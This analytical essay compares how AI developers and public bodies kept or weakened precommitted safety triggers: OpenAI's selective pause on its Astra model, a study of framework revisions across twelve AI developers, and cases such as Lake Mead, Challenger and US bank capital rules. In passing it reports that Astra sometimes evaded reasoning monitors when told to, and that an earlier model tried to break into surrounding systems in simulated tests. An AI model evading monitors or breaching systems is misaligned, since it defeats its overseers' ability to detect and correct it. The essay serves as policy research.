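OpenAI reports that the response was also very expensive and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the limits on Astra would keep some agencies and businesses from using it to fix their own security flaws.

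A complete halt might have been counterproductive, because OpenAI would have had more trouble finding out how dangerous Astra was or making it safer. It used the smaller-scale training to study how its models behaved and to check its safeguards, and it moved safety research to the secure systems first. The clause required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards, but for much of the work the company waited until it had met them.

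The first objection to OpenAI concerns the word "halt", because some training of Astra met the new controls and continued. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work, "but neither is stopping". The leading companies, it said, had settled on the milder term "pacing", and a company can pace its work almost indefinitely without stopping.

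Whether OpenAI broke its rule depends on when Astra reached the threshold and when OpenAI had specified the standards. OpenAI says it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, when it already considered the safeguards sufficient. On that timeline, the rule never required a halt.

But in February OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only because it could not rule that rating out. If it had treated Astra the same way, the halt would have begun on 7 August and lasted until the standards were ready. OpenAI had defined many of its new security requirements by 18 August and restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting stricter requirements in place. Some Astra training continued before the standards were ready, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to halt.

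OpenAI could reply that the framework does not oblige it to treat a model as Critical when it only suspects that the model has crossed the threshold. For models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, the framework calls for "extreme caution" and additional safeguards during development, and OpenAI applied both. This reply fits the text, but it means that OpenAI could have avoided the halt by waiting to make the determination until its safeguards were ready. The dates alone do not show that it delayed on purpose. It had to run more tests, and the evidence it published in September was much stronger than what it had published in August.

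Anthropic's defenders had argued that a hard trigger discourages a company from honestly declaring that a threshold has been crossed. OpenAI's declaration counts against that argument, but the order of events also limits how much. OpenAI cleared Astra for release in the same announcement, so the declaration could no longer stop anything. The company risked more with its admission on 7 August, when it did not yet know how long the delay would last.

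Nobody outside OpenAI had to agree that the safeguards were good enough, but the company did publish test results. When people or programs tried to get around its safety training in tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did.

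OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, describes a weakness in one of the company's main safeguards, which is reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found this worrying but did not delay the release, since Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. That judgment may be right, but it also allowed the company to start selling its most capable model. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* had warned in August that there was no referee, and that the real test would be whether the pause held under commercial pressure.

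On balance, the trigger did change what OpenAI did, but the response was weaker than the one OpenAI had written down. OpenAI paused selectively instead of halting and left the framework's text unchanged, which amounts to a mild redefinition in practice. The need to keep testing was a good reason for an exception, but OpenAI could have written that exception into the framework before it had a model the exception covered.

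### The promised rewrite

OpenAI had expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not announce a rewrite until 18 August, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra had done so. The company said that day that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and covered training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was already under way. OpenAI had promised in February to clarify the condition about autonomy. It had also said in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on legal requirements, that it would keep using and developing the Preparedness Framework.

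On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI said it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The requirement could become stricter than the 2025 rules, because it would apply before a model had crossed any threshold.

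OpenAI seems not to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by mid-November. Its *Safety* news page lists nine items from 7 October to 9 November, and none is a new framework. On 5 November the company launched GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview of its safeguards at each stage from research to release.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework still contains the wording that the company called ambiguous in February. It also requires OpenAI to halt development without defining the Critical standard that would allow work to resume. OpenAI has described many of its new controls in separate announcements, but it has not said which of them a future Critical model must have before development can continue, so it can change them from one model to the next without amending the framework. If the new version of the framework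 makes these controls fixed requirements, the selective pause in August will look like a reasonable step towards a better rule. If it only replaces "halt" with "pace", OpenAI will have formally loosened the commitment after a model reached the threshold.

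## How twelve AI developers revised their safety frameworks

Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, and OpenAI halted less than its framework said it would. Two companies are too few to tell whether this is normal, so *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from across the industry. When developers made a substantive change to an existing commitment, they weakened or removed it 75 percent of the time, and their announcements usually didn't make clear what had changed. But only seven of the twelve developers with frameworks had revised them, and language models did much of the classifying.

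### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and any changelogs, blog posts or other explanations of revisions that the developers had published. The seven developers that had revised their frameworks were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu analysed 12 of their 19 revisions. Anthropic had published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, for five of the remaining seven revisions.

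The study tracks commitments, meaning statements in which a developer says it will or may do something. Zhu compared each commitment in the older version of a framework with the newer version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. Commitments found only in the newer version counted as additions.

A change is material if it affects a commitment's scope or threshold, who must act, how binding it is, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. If a change makes a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counts it as a weakening.

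Zhu then asked what a person would learn from the developer's account alone. A change is announced if the account reveals that this commitment moved in this direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without making the direction or substance clear. Otherwise it is silent. With M material changes, of which P are partially announced and S are silent:

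strict silent revision rate = (S + P) ÷ M

lenient silent revision rate = S ÷ M

Suppose an invented developer makes five material changes.

| Change | Direction | What the changelog says | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every six months instead of every three | Weakened | "We now test every six months instead of every three" | Announced |
| Outside experts "may" test the model, instead of "will" | Weakened | "We revised our rules on outside experts" | Partially announced |
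| The developer will "consider" a pause, instead of pausing | Weakened | Nothing | Silent |
| More staff need security checks | Strengthened | "We extended security checks to more staff" | Announced |
| A new yearly report | Added | "We will publish a yearly report" | Announced |

The strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 40 percent, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5 = 20 percent. The share of weakenings leaves out the addition, so it is 3 ÷ 4 = 75 percent.

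### What the counts show

The 12 revisions Zhu examined contain 710 commitments, about 540 of which come from the older versions. Developers weakened, removed or moved 43 percent of the older commitments, strengthened 14 percent and left 43 percent materially unchanged. They also added 173 commitments. If additions count as changes, the weakened, removed and moved commitments make up just under half of all changes. A framework can therefore grow even as developers weaken many of its commitments, but a new promise to publish a report is a poor replacement for a promise to stop.

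Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the developer and contain 392 material changes in total. Developers announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is 64 percent if partially announced changes count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30 percent if they do not (the lenient rate). How weakenings compare with strengthenings depends on which rate is used.

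| | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 57 (30%) | 26 (48%) |
| Partially announced | 69 (37%) | 12 (22%) |
| Silent | 61 (33%) | 16 (30%) |

On the strict measure, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the two rates were nearly equal. Developers were about as likely to omit a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but they described weakenings more vaguely. The vagueness need not be deliberate, because changelog writers may be most eager to describe what they have added.

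Zhu also reports separate rates for triggers, which set when a developer must test and which result crosses a threshold, and for the consequences of crossing one. The strict rate was 60 percent for triggers and 53 percent for consequences, both slightly better than average. Developers left out 18 percent of changes to triggers altogether, and 28 percent of changes to consequences. With about 60 changes in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. Changes to governance rules were the least visible, with a strict rate of 78 percent.

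The totals for each developer vary widely.

| Developer | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2 revisions) | 103 | 14 | 48 | 62% | 24% |
| xAI (4) | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |
| OpenAI (1) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind (2) | 23 | 17 | 19 | 63% | 27% |
| Meta (1) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
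| Naver (1) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| Microsoft (1) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |

Anthropic accounts for almost half of all weakenings, partly because its frameworks originally contained the most commitments. Excluding Anthropic, the share of weakenings falls from 75 to 67 percent. Meta is the only developer that strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of silent changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy is more than 14,000 words long, yet 67 percent of the changes counted as silent under the strict measure. Google DeepMind explained its 2026 revision in 358 words and had the lowest rate on that measure, 48 percent. An essay on why a company changed its policy can easily omit what it changed, which is the main argument for requiring developers to list every change.

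### Google DeepMind's two revisions

Zhu found 17 weakenings and seven strengthenings in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and the company had not fully announced any of the weakenings. The new version did cover more kinds of risk, and Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called it "our most comprehensive approach yet" when they announced it.

One threshold that Google DeepMind revised concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 set it at a model that "can or has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially, "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 dropped the number, replaced the baseline period with "historical rates", and required that the model had already "been used" this way, so a model that could accelerate research but had not yet done so no longer counted. The announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened". Anthropic's difficulties with a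 similar threshold show that even with a number it can be hard to determine whether a model has crossed the line, but without one outsiders can hardly dispute the developer's conclusion.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the same revision weakened Google DeepMind's framework in other ways. The company had promised that new tests and threat research "will" lead it to update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough. In version 3.0, it said that it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. It also replaced the names of three councils that reviewed its decisions with "appropriate governance function".

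Version 3.1, published in April 2026, was better. In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI welcomed the stronger security standard and the new thresholds for harm that is significant but not yet severe, and noted that the framework never explains the difference between "significant" and "severe". Zhu counted ten strengthenings and six weakenings. Google DeepMind fully announced eight of the strengthenings and none of the weakenings.

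Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is supposed to reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, the company analyses the risk. Under an unusual provision, if the company finds the risk acceptable and the dangerous level still distant, its response "may include updating the alert threshold". This is sensible if the original alert came too early, and Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly let the company replace an overcautious test. But it also means that Google DeepMind can respond to a trigger by moving it, based on its own judgment.

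### Meta and xAI

The framework Meta published in February 2025 covered models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". By late March, Meta had replaced the file with one that covered only models that exceed those capabilities. Zhu found that both files carried the same version number, 1.1.

In 2026 Meta openly replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described as "more rigorous". This is largely fair. A model used to reach the highest threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, but now it needs only to "substantially contribute" to one. Meta also promises to publish a safety report with each frontier model release.

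Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and said so in its changelog. Zhu counts this as a weakening, though a mixed one. The old version already directed staff to reduce the risk to a moderate level, which suggests that the model could then be released. The new one requires strong evidence that the safeguards can withstand attack, so the practical difference may be small.

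xAI explained none of its four revisions. According to Stelling and colleagues, between February and August 2025 it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Its February draft had also set specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and the final framework in August no longer contained them. A draft is not a promise, and xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly chosen. But a company that removes a limit just after exceeding it, and gives no reason, invites the conclusion that the limit had become inconvenient.

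In June 2026 xAI dropped another numerical limit, the requirement that its models be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, and replaced it with general criteria for acceptable risk. The old limit was too loose to give much protection, but outsiders could at least check whether a model met it.

### How reliable the counts are

Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of classification. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and checked a sample of the rest. Further checks also relied on Claude models. No other person classified the changes independently, and Zhu had written the classification rules and was testing a hypothesis about the result. Having Anthropic's model classify Anthropic's revisions is also awkward, though the results were not favorable to the company.

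Most changes were still classified as weakenings after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries, with the share falling only from 77 to 75 percent. The strict rate fell from 67 to 64 percent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent because Zhu reclassified many silent changes as partially announced. When two other Claude models classified a sample of 50 entries, their agreement with Zhu about announcements was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

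The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divides the text into commitments. Suppose the rule on outside experts in the invented example had been split into three commitments, covering who they are, when they test and what they may see. If the developer weakened all three, the same vague line in the changelog would count as partially announcing three changes instead of one. The strict rate would rise from 40 to 57 percent (4 ÷ 7), and the lenient rate would fall from 20 to 14 percent (1 ÷ 7). When Zhu grouped the real changes by section of the framework, the strict rate was 49 percent and the lenient rate 20 percent.

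The evidence that developers explain weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings is weaker than it looks. Zhu's test gives a probability of about 2 percent that chance alone would produce a gap this large, but it treats every change as independent, when one team usually explains all the changes in a revision. Zhu warns about this problem when comparing types of changelog, and it also applies here. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, but some of these contained only two or four strengthenings.

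The study also does not measure erosion, because Zhu counted all changes equally without asking whether new evidence justified them. Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework every twelve months instead of every six therefore counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

A weaker text also does not necessarily mean weaker practice. California can now fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less even if they change nothing else. Practice can also fall short of the text. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI had committed to sharing test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

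### How much the frameworks promised

A revision can only weaken what a framework already contained. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a developer identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its decisions.

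Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for the version of its policy that still contained the pause commitment. OpenAI followed with 33 percent, then G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, with 24. Meta received 21 percent, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 16. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place warrants some caution.

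The scores are low partly because the criteria are deliberately demanding. But a developer that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was in commitments that at least one competitor had already made. The scores do not measure whether the commitments were good, because a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold that it had set far too high.

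No developer scored above 50 percent on commitments to pause. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and executives usually had the final say. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide whether the condition holds and whether to act. Stelling and colleagues nevertheless gave xAI the same 50 percent as OpenAI, whose promise to halt was much firmer, so small differences in the scores deserve little weight.

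Stelling and colleagues also found that several developers judged their own risks or safeguards against those of competitors, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their escape clauses. If one company weakens its safeguards, a second can cite that to justify weakening its own, and a third can cite both. Each decision can be defensible on its own while the total risk grows. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has raised much the same concern about competition as Anthropic.

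Recent revisions differ on whether to judge a model's risk relative to competitors' models. Meta dropped the word "uniquely", which might have excluded a model no more dangerous than its rivals. Google DeepMind added competitors' models to its risk assessment in version 3.0 and kept them in version 3.1. It may now accept security for a dangerous model that matches what other companies apply to similar models, even if that is below the level its own framework recommends.

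## Why triggers gave way in some cases and held in others

Most of the triggers that held required a response that somebody had already prepared and agreed to fund. Those that gave way required something nobody had arranged, such as moving families out of their houses without compensation or stopping work on a company's main product.

| Case | Who set the trigger | Who made the determination | Who bore the cost of the response | Form of erosion | What happened |
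|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Bay, planned retreat | The council | Nobody, although the council had the measurements | Beachfront owners | Delay, then redefinition | No building is known to have moved, and the owners kept their walls |
| Thames Estuary, upriver defences | Environment Agency | Environment Agency | Taxpayers, landowners and businesses, mostly in later decades | None | The agency brought the deadline forward by 15 years |
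| Lake Mead, cuts for 2022 | Interior and the states | Reclamation | Water users in Arizona and Nevada | None | The cuts took effect on schedule |
| Lake Mead, cuts for 2023 | Interior and the states | Reclamation | Water users in Arizona and Nevada | Redefinition in form, but probably not erosion | Cuts took effect, but smaller ones, and California owed nothing |
| Northern cod | Government scientists | Scientists assessed the stock, and the minister set the catch | Fishing communities | None in the new limit, arguably some in the catches allowed before it | The minister reopened the fishery against her officials' advice |
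| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Minor redefinition of the security standard | Anthropic activated the safeguards while still in doubt |
| Anthropic, pause commitment | Anthropic | Nobody | Anthropic, its staff and its investors would have | Redefinition | Anthropic dropped the commitment before it came due |
| Anthropic, AI research threshold | Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR as outside reviewer | Anthropic, though little fell due at once | Mild delay | Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026 |
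| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Explaining away | OpenAI released the model without the disputed safeguards |
| OpenAI, Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI and some customers | Mild redefinition in practice | OpenAI paused some of the work and released the model within a month |
| Framework revisions by seven AI developers | Each developer | Each developer | Each developer | Not measured | 75 percent of changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them |

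Few of these triggers have both been reached and required much sacrifice. The Thames deadline is years away, and Anthropic's AI research threshold required little beyond what the company was already doing. The best example of a trigger that held is the Lake Mead schedule, under which Arizona gave up about 18 percent of its allocation in 2022.

### The incentive to carry on

A simple calculation explains why a decision-maker might break a promise that is worth keeping. Let p be the chance that carrying on leads to a harm of size H, and let C be the cost of stopping. Stopping is right if

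pH > C

The decision-maker bears only a share s of the harm, but also pays a penalty R for reneging, such as lost trust or the resignation of valued staff. A self-interested decision-maker therefore stops only if

spH + R > C

As an illustration, suppose a one-in-ten chance of a harm of 200, so that pH = 20, with C = 12 and s = 0.3. Stopping is right because 20 is more than 12. But the decision-maker expects to bear only 0.3 × 20 = 6 of the harm, so R must exceed 6.

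| Situation | Harm averted | Cost of stopping | Is stopping right? | Penalty needed to make the decision-maker stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 20 | 12 | Yes | More than 6 |
| A rival makes stopping more expensive | 20 | 18 | Yes, narrowly | More than 12 |
| A rival would cause half the harm anyway | 10 | 12 | No | More than 9 |

In the second row, the rival raises the cost by half and doubles the penalty needed. This row may understate the case for stopping. Customers who move to a rival stop paying the company but still get a product, so the loss to society may have risen much less than the loss to the company.

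The third row is closer to what Anthropic argued in February 2026 about pausing alone. With these numbers, stopping is the wrong choice, yet a penalty of 10 would force the company to stop. But a company in the second row would like everyone to believe it is in the third, and outsiders can rarely check which row it is in.

The calculation also assumes that the decision-maker bears the whole cost of stopping, which was not true at Byron Bay. If the council had borne a quarter of the 12, or 3, its own share of the harm would have been reason enough to act. The owners shifted some of their cost back to the council by suing it and lobbying councillors.

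### Vague indicators

A penalty for reneging works only if people can tell that someone has reneged. If they have a one-in-four chance of noticing, the penalty has to be four times as large, so the 6 in the first row becomes 24.

Anthropic wrote in 2026 that its capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". That ambiguity made its promise less useful to keep. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act, but its own uncertainty weakened the case.

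Developers have sometimes made triggers vaguer when revising them. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from their triggers, as when Google DeepMind cut "2x" from its threshold for AI research.

But vagueness explains only some of the failures. Byron's council knew the distance from each building to the escarpment and still did nothing. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on ambiguous evidence, because its policy at the time required it to act as if the threshold had been crossed when there was serious doubt. Ambiguous evidence does the most damage when the rule lets the decision-maker carry on until someone proves the danger.

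### Normalization of deviance

People can also lose sight of the risk they are taking. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping between sections of the booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but NASA kept flying.

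Each decision to fly made sense to the people who made it. After a flight with damaged seals, the next might have little or no damage, which convinced engineers they had fixed the problem. Some damage occurred in circumstances so unusual that nobody expected them to recur. Eventually damage became so common that it looked like normal performance. Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance.

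NASA held a formal review before each launch, open to challenge from other specialists. But the reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for information, so they approved each decision, and the next assessment started from that approval. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy because, although everyone knew about the damage and nobody had to conceal it, the way NASA divided its work hid how serious the problem was from those responsible for oversight.

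The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. This was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every flight had a one-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

0.96²⁴ ≈ 38 percent

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them, and the shuttle launched at 36°F. The engineers had proposed the 53°F limit in the hours before the launch, so it was not a precommitted trigger, and they lacked the data to persuade the managers. If NASA had adopted such a limit years earlier, the managers would have had to justify breaking it.

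Normalization lowers the decision-maker's estimate of p, the probability of harm. If staff come to believe that harm is half as likely as it really is, they will put the expected harm at 10 instead of 20. Because 10 is less than the cost of stopping, which is 12, they will carry on in good faith.

The closest parallel among the cases is the "stewardship" fishery for northern cod, whose catch grew for years while the stock was officially classed as critical. No collapse followed, so each year's catch could make a somewhat larger one seem safe. The parallel is imperfect because the larger catches may well have been harmless.

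Vaughan also notes that NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. An organization can therefore get used to weak warning signs even if it responds well to clear ones.

### Separating display from practice

An organization may publicly maintain a promise while doing something else. Brunsson (1986), in *Organizing for Inconsistencies*, studied Swedish municipalities that faced demands they could not all meet. In one city, politicians ranked 44 possible investments before an election, put a new school first and campaigned on building it as soon as possible. A few weeks after the election, they ranked the school next to last. The following year's budget included four other projects, and the city carried out only one of them, a new town hall.

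Brunsson argues that organizations can satisfy one group with what they say, another with what they decide and a third with what they do. This does not require dishonest individuals, because different departments may produce the statements, decisions and actions.

Byron Bay's planned retreat policy formally put the public beach first, but the owners kept their houses. Anthropic may be a similar case, since in 2025 it reissued its pause commitment twice while staff could already read early discussion of a policy without one. The people who maintained the old policy and those who worked on the new one could all have been sincere.

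Brunsson also thinks decisions meant to start an action are much less likely to lead to action than decisions that approve what staff have already done or want to do. A precommitted trigger is supposed to start something, but several determinations by AI developers look more like approvals. Anthropic activated ASL-3 once it had built the classifiers. OpenAI had already built the safeguards when it accepted that GPT-5.3-Codex needed them, and it designated Astra as Critical in the same announcement in which it cleared the model for release.

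A favourable explanation for this pattern is that developers prepare early, so their safeguards are ready when the determination comes. Anthropic intended its policy to make staff do this, and reports that it developed the classifiers to comply. The less favourable explanation is that developers delay the determination until it would impose little burden on them. The best test is a case where the warning arrives before the safeguards are ready. Astra's did so on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI restricted much of its work but not all of it.

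Zhu tried to determine whether Vaughan's mechanism or Brunsson's better explains the revisions of safety frameworks. Vaughan's mechanism, structural secrecy, would cause changelog writers to miss many changes, but gives them no reason to miss weakenings more often than other changes. In Brunsson's account, developers separate display from practice, so weakenings should be harder to see than other changes. Zhu found that they were, and favoured Brunsson's account without inferring intent. The evidence is slight because the difference in visibility depends on how one counts partial announcements.

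### Turnover

Breaking a commitment is less embarrassing for people who didn't make it. Byron's council adopted planned retreat in 1988 and voted for a rock wall 26 years later. By then the councillors and some of the owners had changed, so people on both sides may not have felt bound by what others had agreed.

Organizations can also forget the reasons for a rule. After Challenger, NASA created a new safety office, but without the direct authority the official inquiry had called for. Vaughan reports that other improvements did not last, partly because of budget decisions by the White House and Congress. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of accepting damage from falling foam.

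Turnover is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trigger to fail. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment after 29 months, under the same chief executive. The 1,075-foot trigger at Lake Mead, set in 2007, held 14 years later, presumably after many staff changes at the agencies involved. The states had kept relying on the schedule and had tightened it in 2019, so it was more than a promise inherited from predecessors.

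### Triggers that were badly set

Some triggers fail because nobody should have adopted them in that form. Such a trigger requires stopping even when the expected harm of continuing (pH) is less than the cost of stopping (C), and a decision-maker who abandons it is right to do so.

Planners' methods may contribute to the problem. Wise, Fazey and colleagues (2014), in *Reconceptualising adaptation to climate change as part of pathways of change*, argue that adaptive planning has mostly assumed an identifiable decision-maker with clear goals. But the Australian coastal councils they describe had small budgets and had to choose between protecting property and retreating, while state policy left liability and compensation unclear. The few councils that had acted did so largely to limit their own legal liability and protect public assets.

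This may help explain the Byron Bay case. A council that fears lawsuits has good reason to attach a retreat condition to a building permit, because it can later say it warned the owner. It has equally good reason not to enforce the condition, because the owner might sue.

Anthropic did not think it could deliver the promised security in time. OpenAI had promised a halt whose end depended on standards it had not yet written. Both weaknesses were foreseeable when the companies made the promises. The weaknesses help explain why the promises gave way, but they are a poor excuse for leaving the promises in place until keeping them was about to become expensive.

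A trigger can also be too weak, which makes it easier to keep. The Lake Mead schedule held, but even its deepest tier would have saved far less water than Reclamation said the basin needed. Some of the triggers listed as successes in the table may therefore have held only because they required too little.

### Public bodies and AI developers

When public bodies respond to a trigger, the burden usually falls on other people, who can vote, lobby and sue. Even a lawsuit that never reaches a verdict can discourage enforcement, as one probably did at Byron Bay. Lawsuits can also reveal how a decision was made, as when the fishers' union obtained the advice that Canada's minister had rejected. Outsiders had no comparable way to obtain the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

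AI developers bear more of the loss themselves when they keep a trigger, because they lose sales and fall behind rivals. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI slowed its work on Astra by itself, though only for weeks. Byron's council did not have to worry about rivals, because no other council could take over its coast if it kept its promise. The states on the Colorado River do compete for water, but one schedule bound all three Lower Basin states.

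Investors are harder to assess. They would probably have disliked a long pause at Anthropic, but some may have welcomed the news that AI was accelerating the company's research.

The greatest difference may be how easily each body can rewrite its rule. Anthropic could revise its policy with its board's approval, and did so eight times in under three years. The Lake Mead schedule rested on an agreement among several states, and Byron's conditions were attached to individual permits and land titles. This may be why Anthropic changed its policy's text, while Reclamation adjusted a reading and Byron's council did nothing. OpenAI is an exception, since it could have amended its framework but chose to interpret it instead.

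### The choice of cases

These cases are well documented largely because people fought over them, so they can't be used to estimate how often triggers fail. Suppose 100 triggers come due and ten give way, and reporters and researchers write about eight of the failures but only nine of the 90 triggers that held. A reader of that coverage would find eight failures in 17 cases, or 47 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent.

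The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Nobody will write about a trigger that everyone has forgotten, so the true failure rate could be higher than it appears from the visible disputes.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced a similar problem when comparing six ways of governing AI. Rost set the criteria for including a case before rating any of them, and examined the main pattern with and without AI developers' voluntary commitments, whose inclusion critics might say had biased the result. Rost still concluded that six cases can suggest patterns but cannot establish causes.

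Without the AI developers, the table has five rows, and only Byron Bay is a clear case of erosion. The idea that public bodies tend to delay acting on triggers while AI developers tend to redefine them therefore depends heavily on one Australian council.

Zhu's study covered every developer with a published framework, so it did not select cases for their notoriety. But it measured changes in wording, and Zhu had no comparable figures for other regulated standards, so nobody can say whether AI developers are unusually bad at disclosing revisions. To find a true rate of failure, researchers would have to list triggers when organizations adopt them and follow each one until it comes due, which could take decades for coastal plans. A 2014 review by Wise and colleagues found many studies of vulnerability to climate change but limited evidence of action.

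Comparisons within a single organization are less prone to this bias. Anthropic had the same chief executive and the same power to rewrite its policy when it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as when it dropped the pause commitment, so neither factor can explain why it acted differently. OpenAI had doubts about both hacking and autonomy for the same model, and it chose caution on hacking but not on autonomy. In both comparisons, the company acted where it had affordable safeguards ready.

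## Institutional protections for triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI were most willing to act on a trigger when the response would do them little damage. An institution can make responding less damaging, make evasion more damaging, or give the decision to someone with less to lose. American banking law uses all three methods to some extent, and two waves of bank failures have tested it.

### A response fixed by law

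Before 1991, American bank supervisors had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to deal with them informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, sampled 72 banks struggling to meet capital standards. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), supervision neither raised capital nor corrected the underlying problem in about half of them. In December 1991, after a long run of failures among savings institutions, Congress required supervisors to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital fell.

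Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes. A bank with $100 million in assets and $96 million in debts has $4 million in capital, or 4 percent of its assets. If it loses $2.5 million on bad loans, it has $1.5 million left, or about 1.5 percent. When a failed bank cannot repay its depositors, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays them from a fund, generally up to $250,000 each.

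The law sorts banks into five categories. The table gives the levels for nationally chartered banks in July 2026, from eCFR's *Capital measures and capital categories*. The first three ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, using progressively stricter definitions of capital. The leverage ratio uses unweighted assets.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage ratio |
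|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Critically undercapitalized | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

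A bank must meet every ratio to count as adequately capitalized, and missing one is enough to put it in a lower category.

The U.S. Code prescribes a response each time a bank falls into a lower capital category. An undercapitalized bank generally has 45 days to submit a plan for rebuilding its capital. It may not pay dividends, and it may not grow until the supervisor accepts the plan. If the bank becomes significantly undercapitalized, the supervisor must take at least one stronger measure, such as making it sell shares or dismiss directors. The bank also then needs permission to pay its senior executives a bonus.

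Once a bank is critically undercapitalized, the supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver, who takes over the bank to sell it or wind it up. The supervisor may do something else only if it records why that would work better and the FDIC agrees in writing. That exception expires after another 90 days unless the supervisor makes a new finding. If the bank is still critically undercapitalized on average during the quarter that begins 270 days after it became so, the supervisor must appoint a receiver. It can avoid this only if the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth, and the heads of both agencies certify that they do not expect it to fail.

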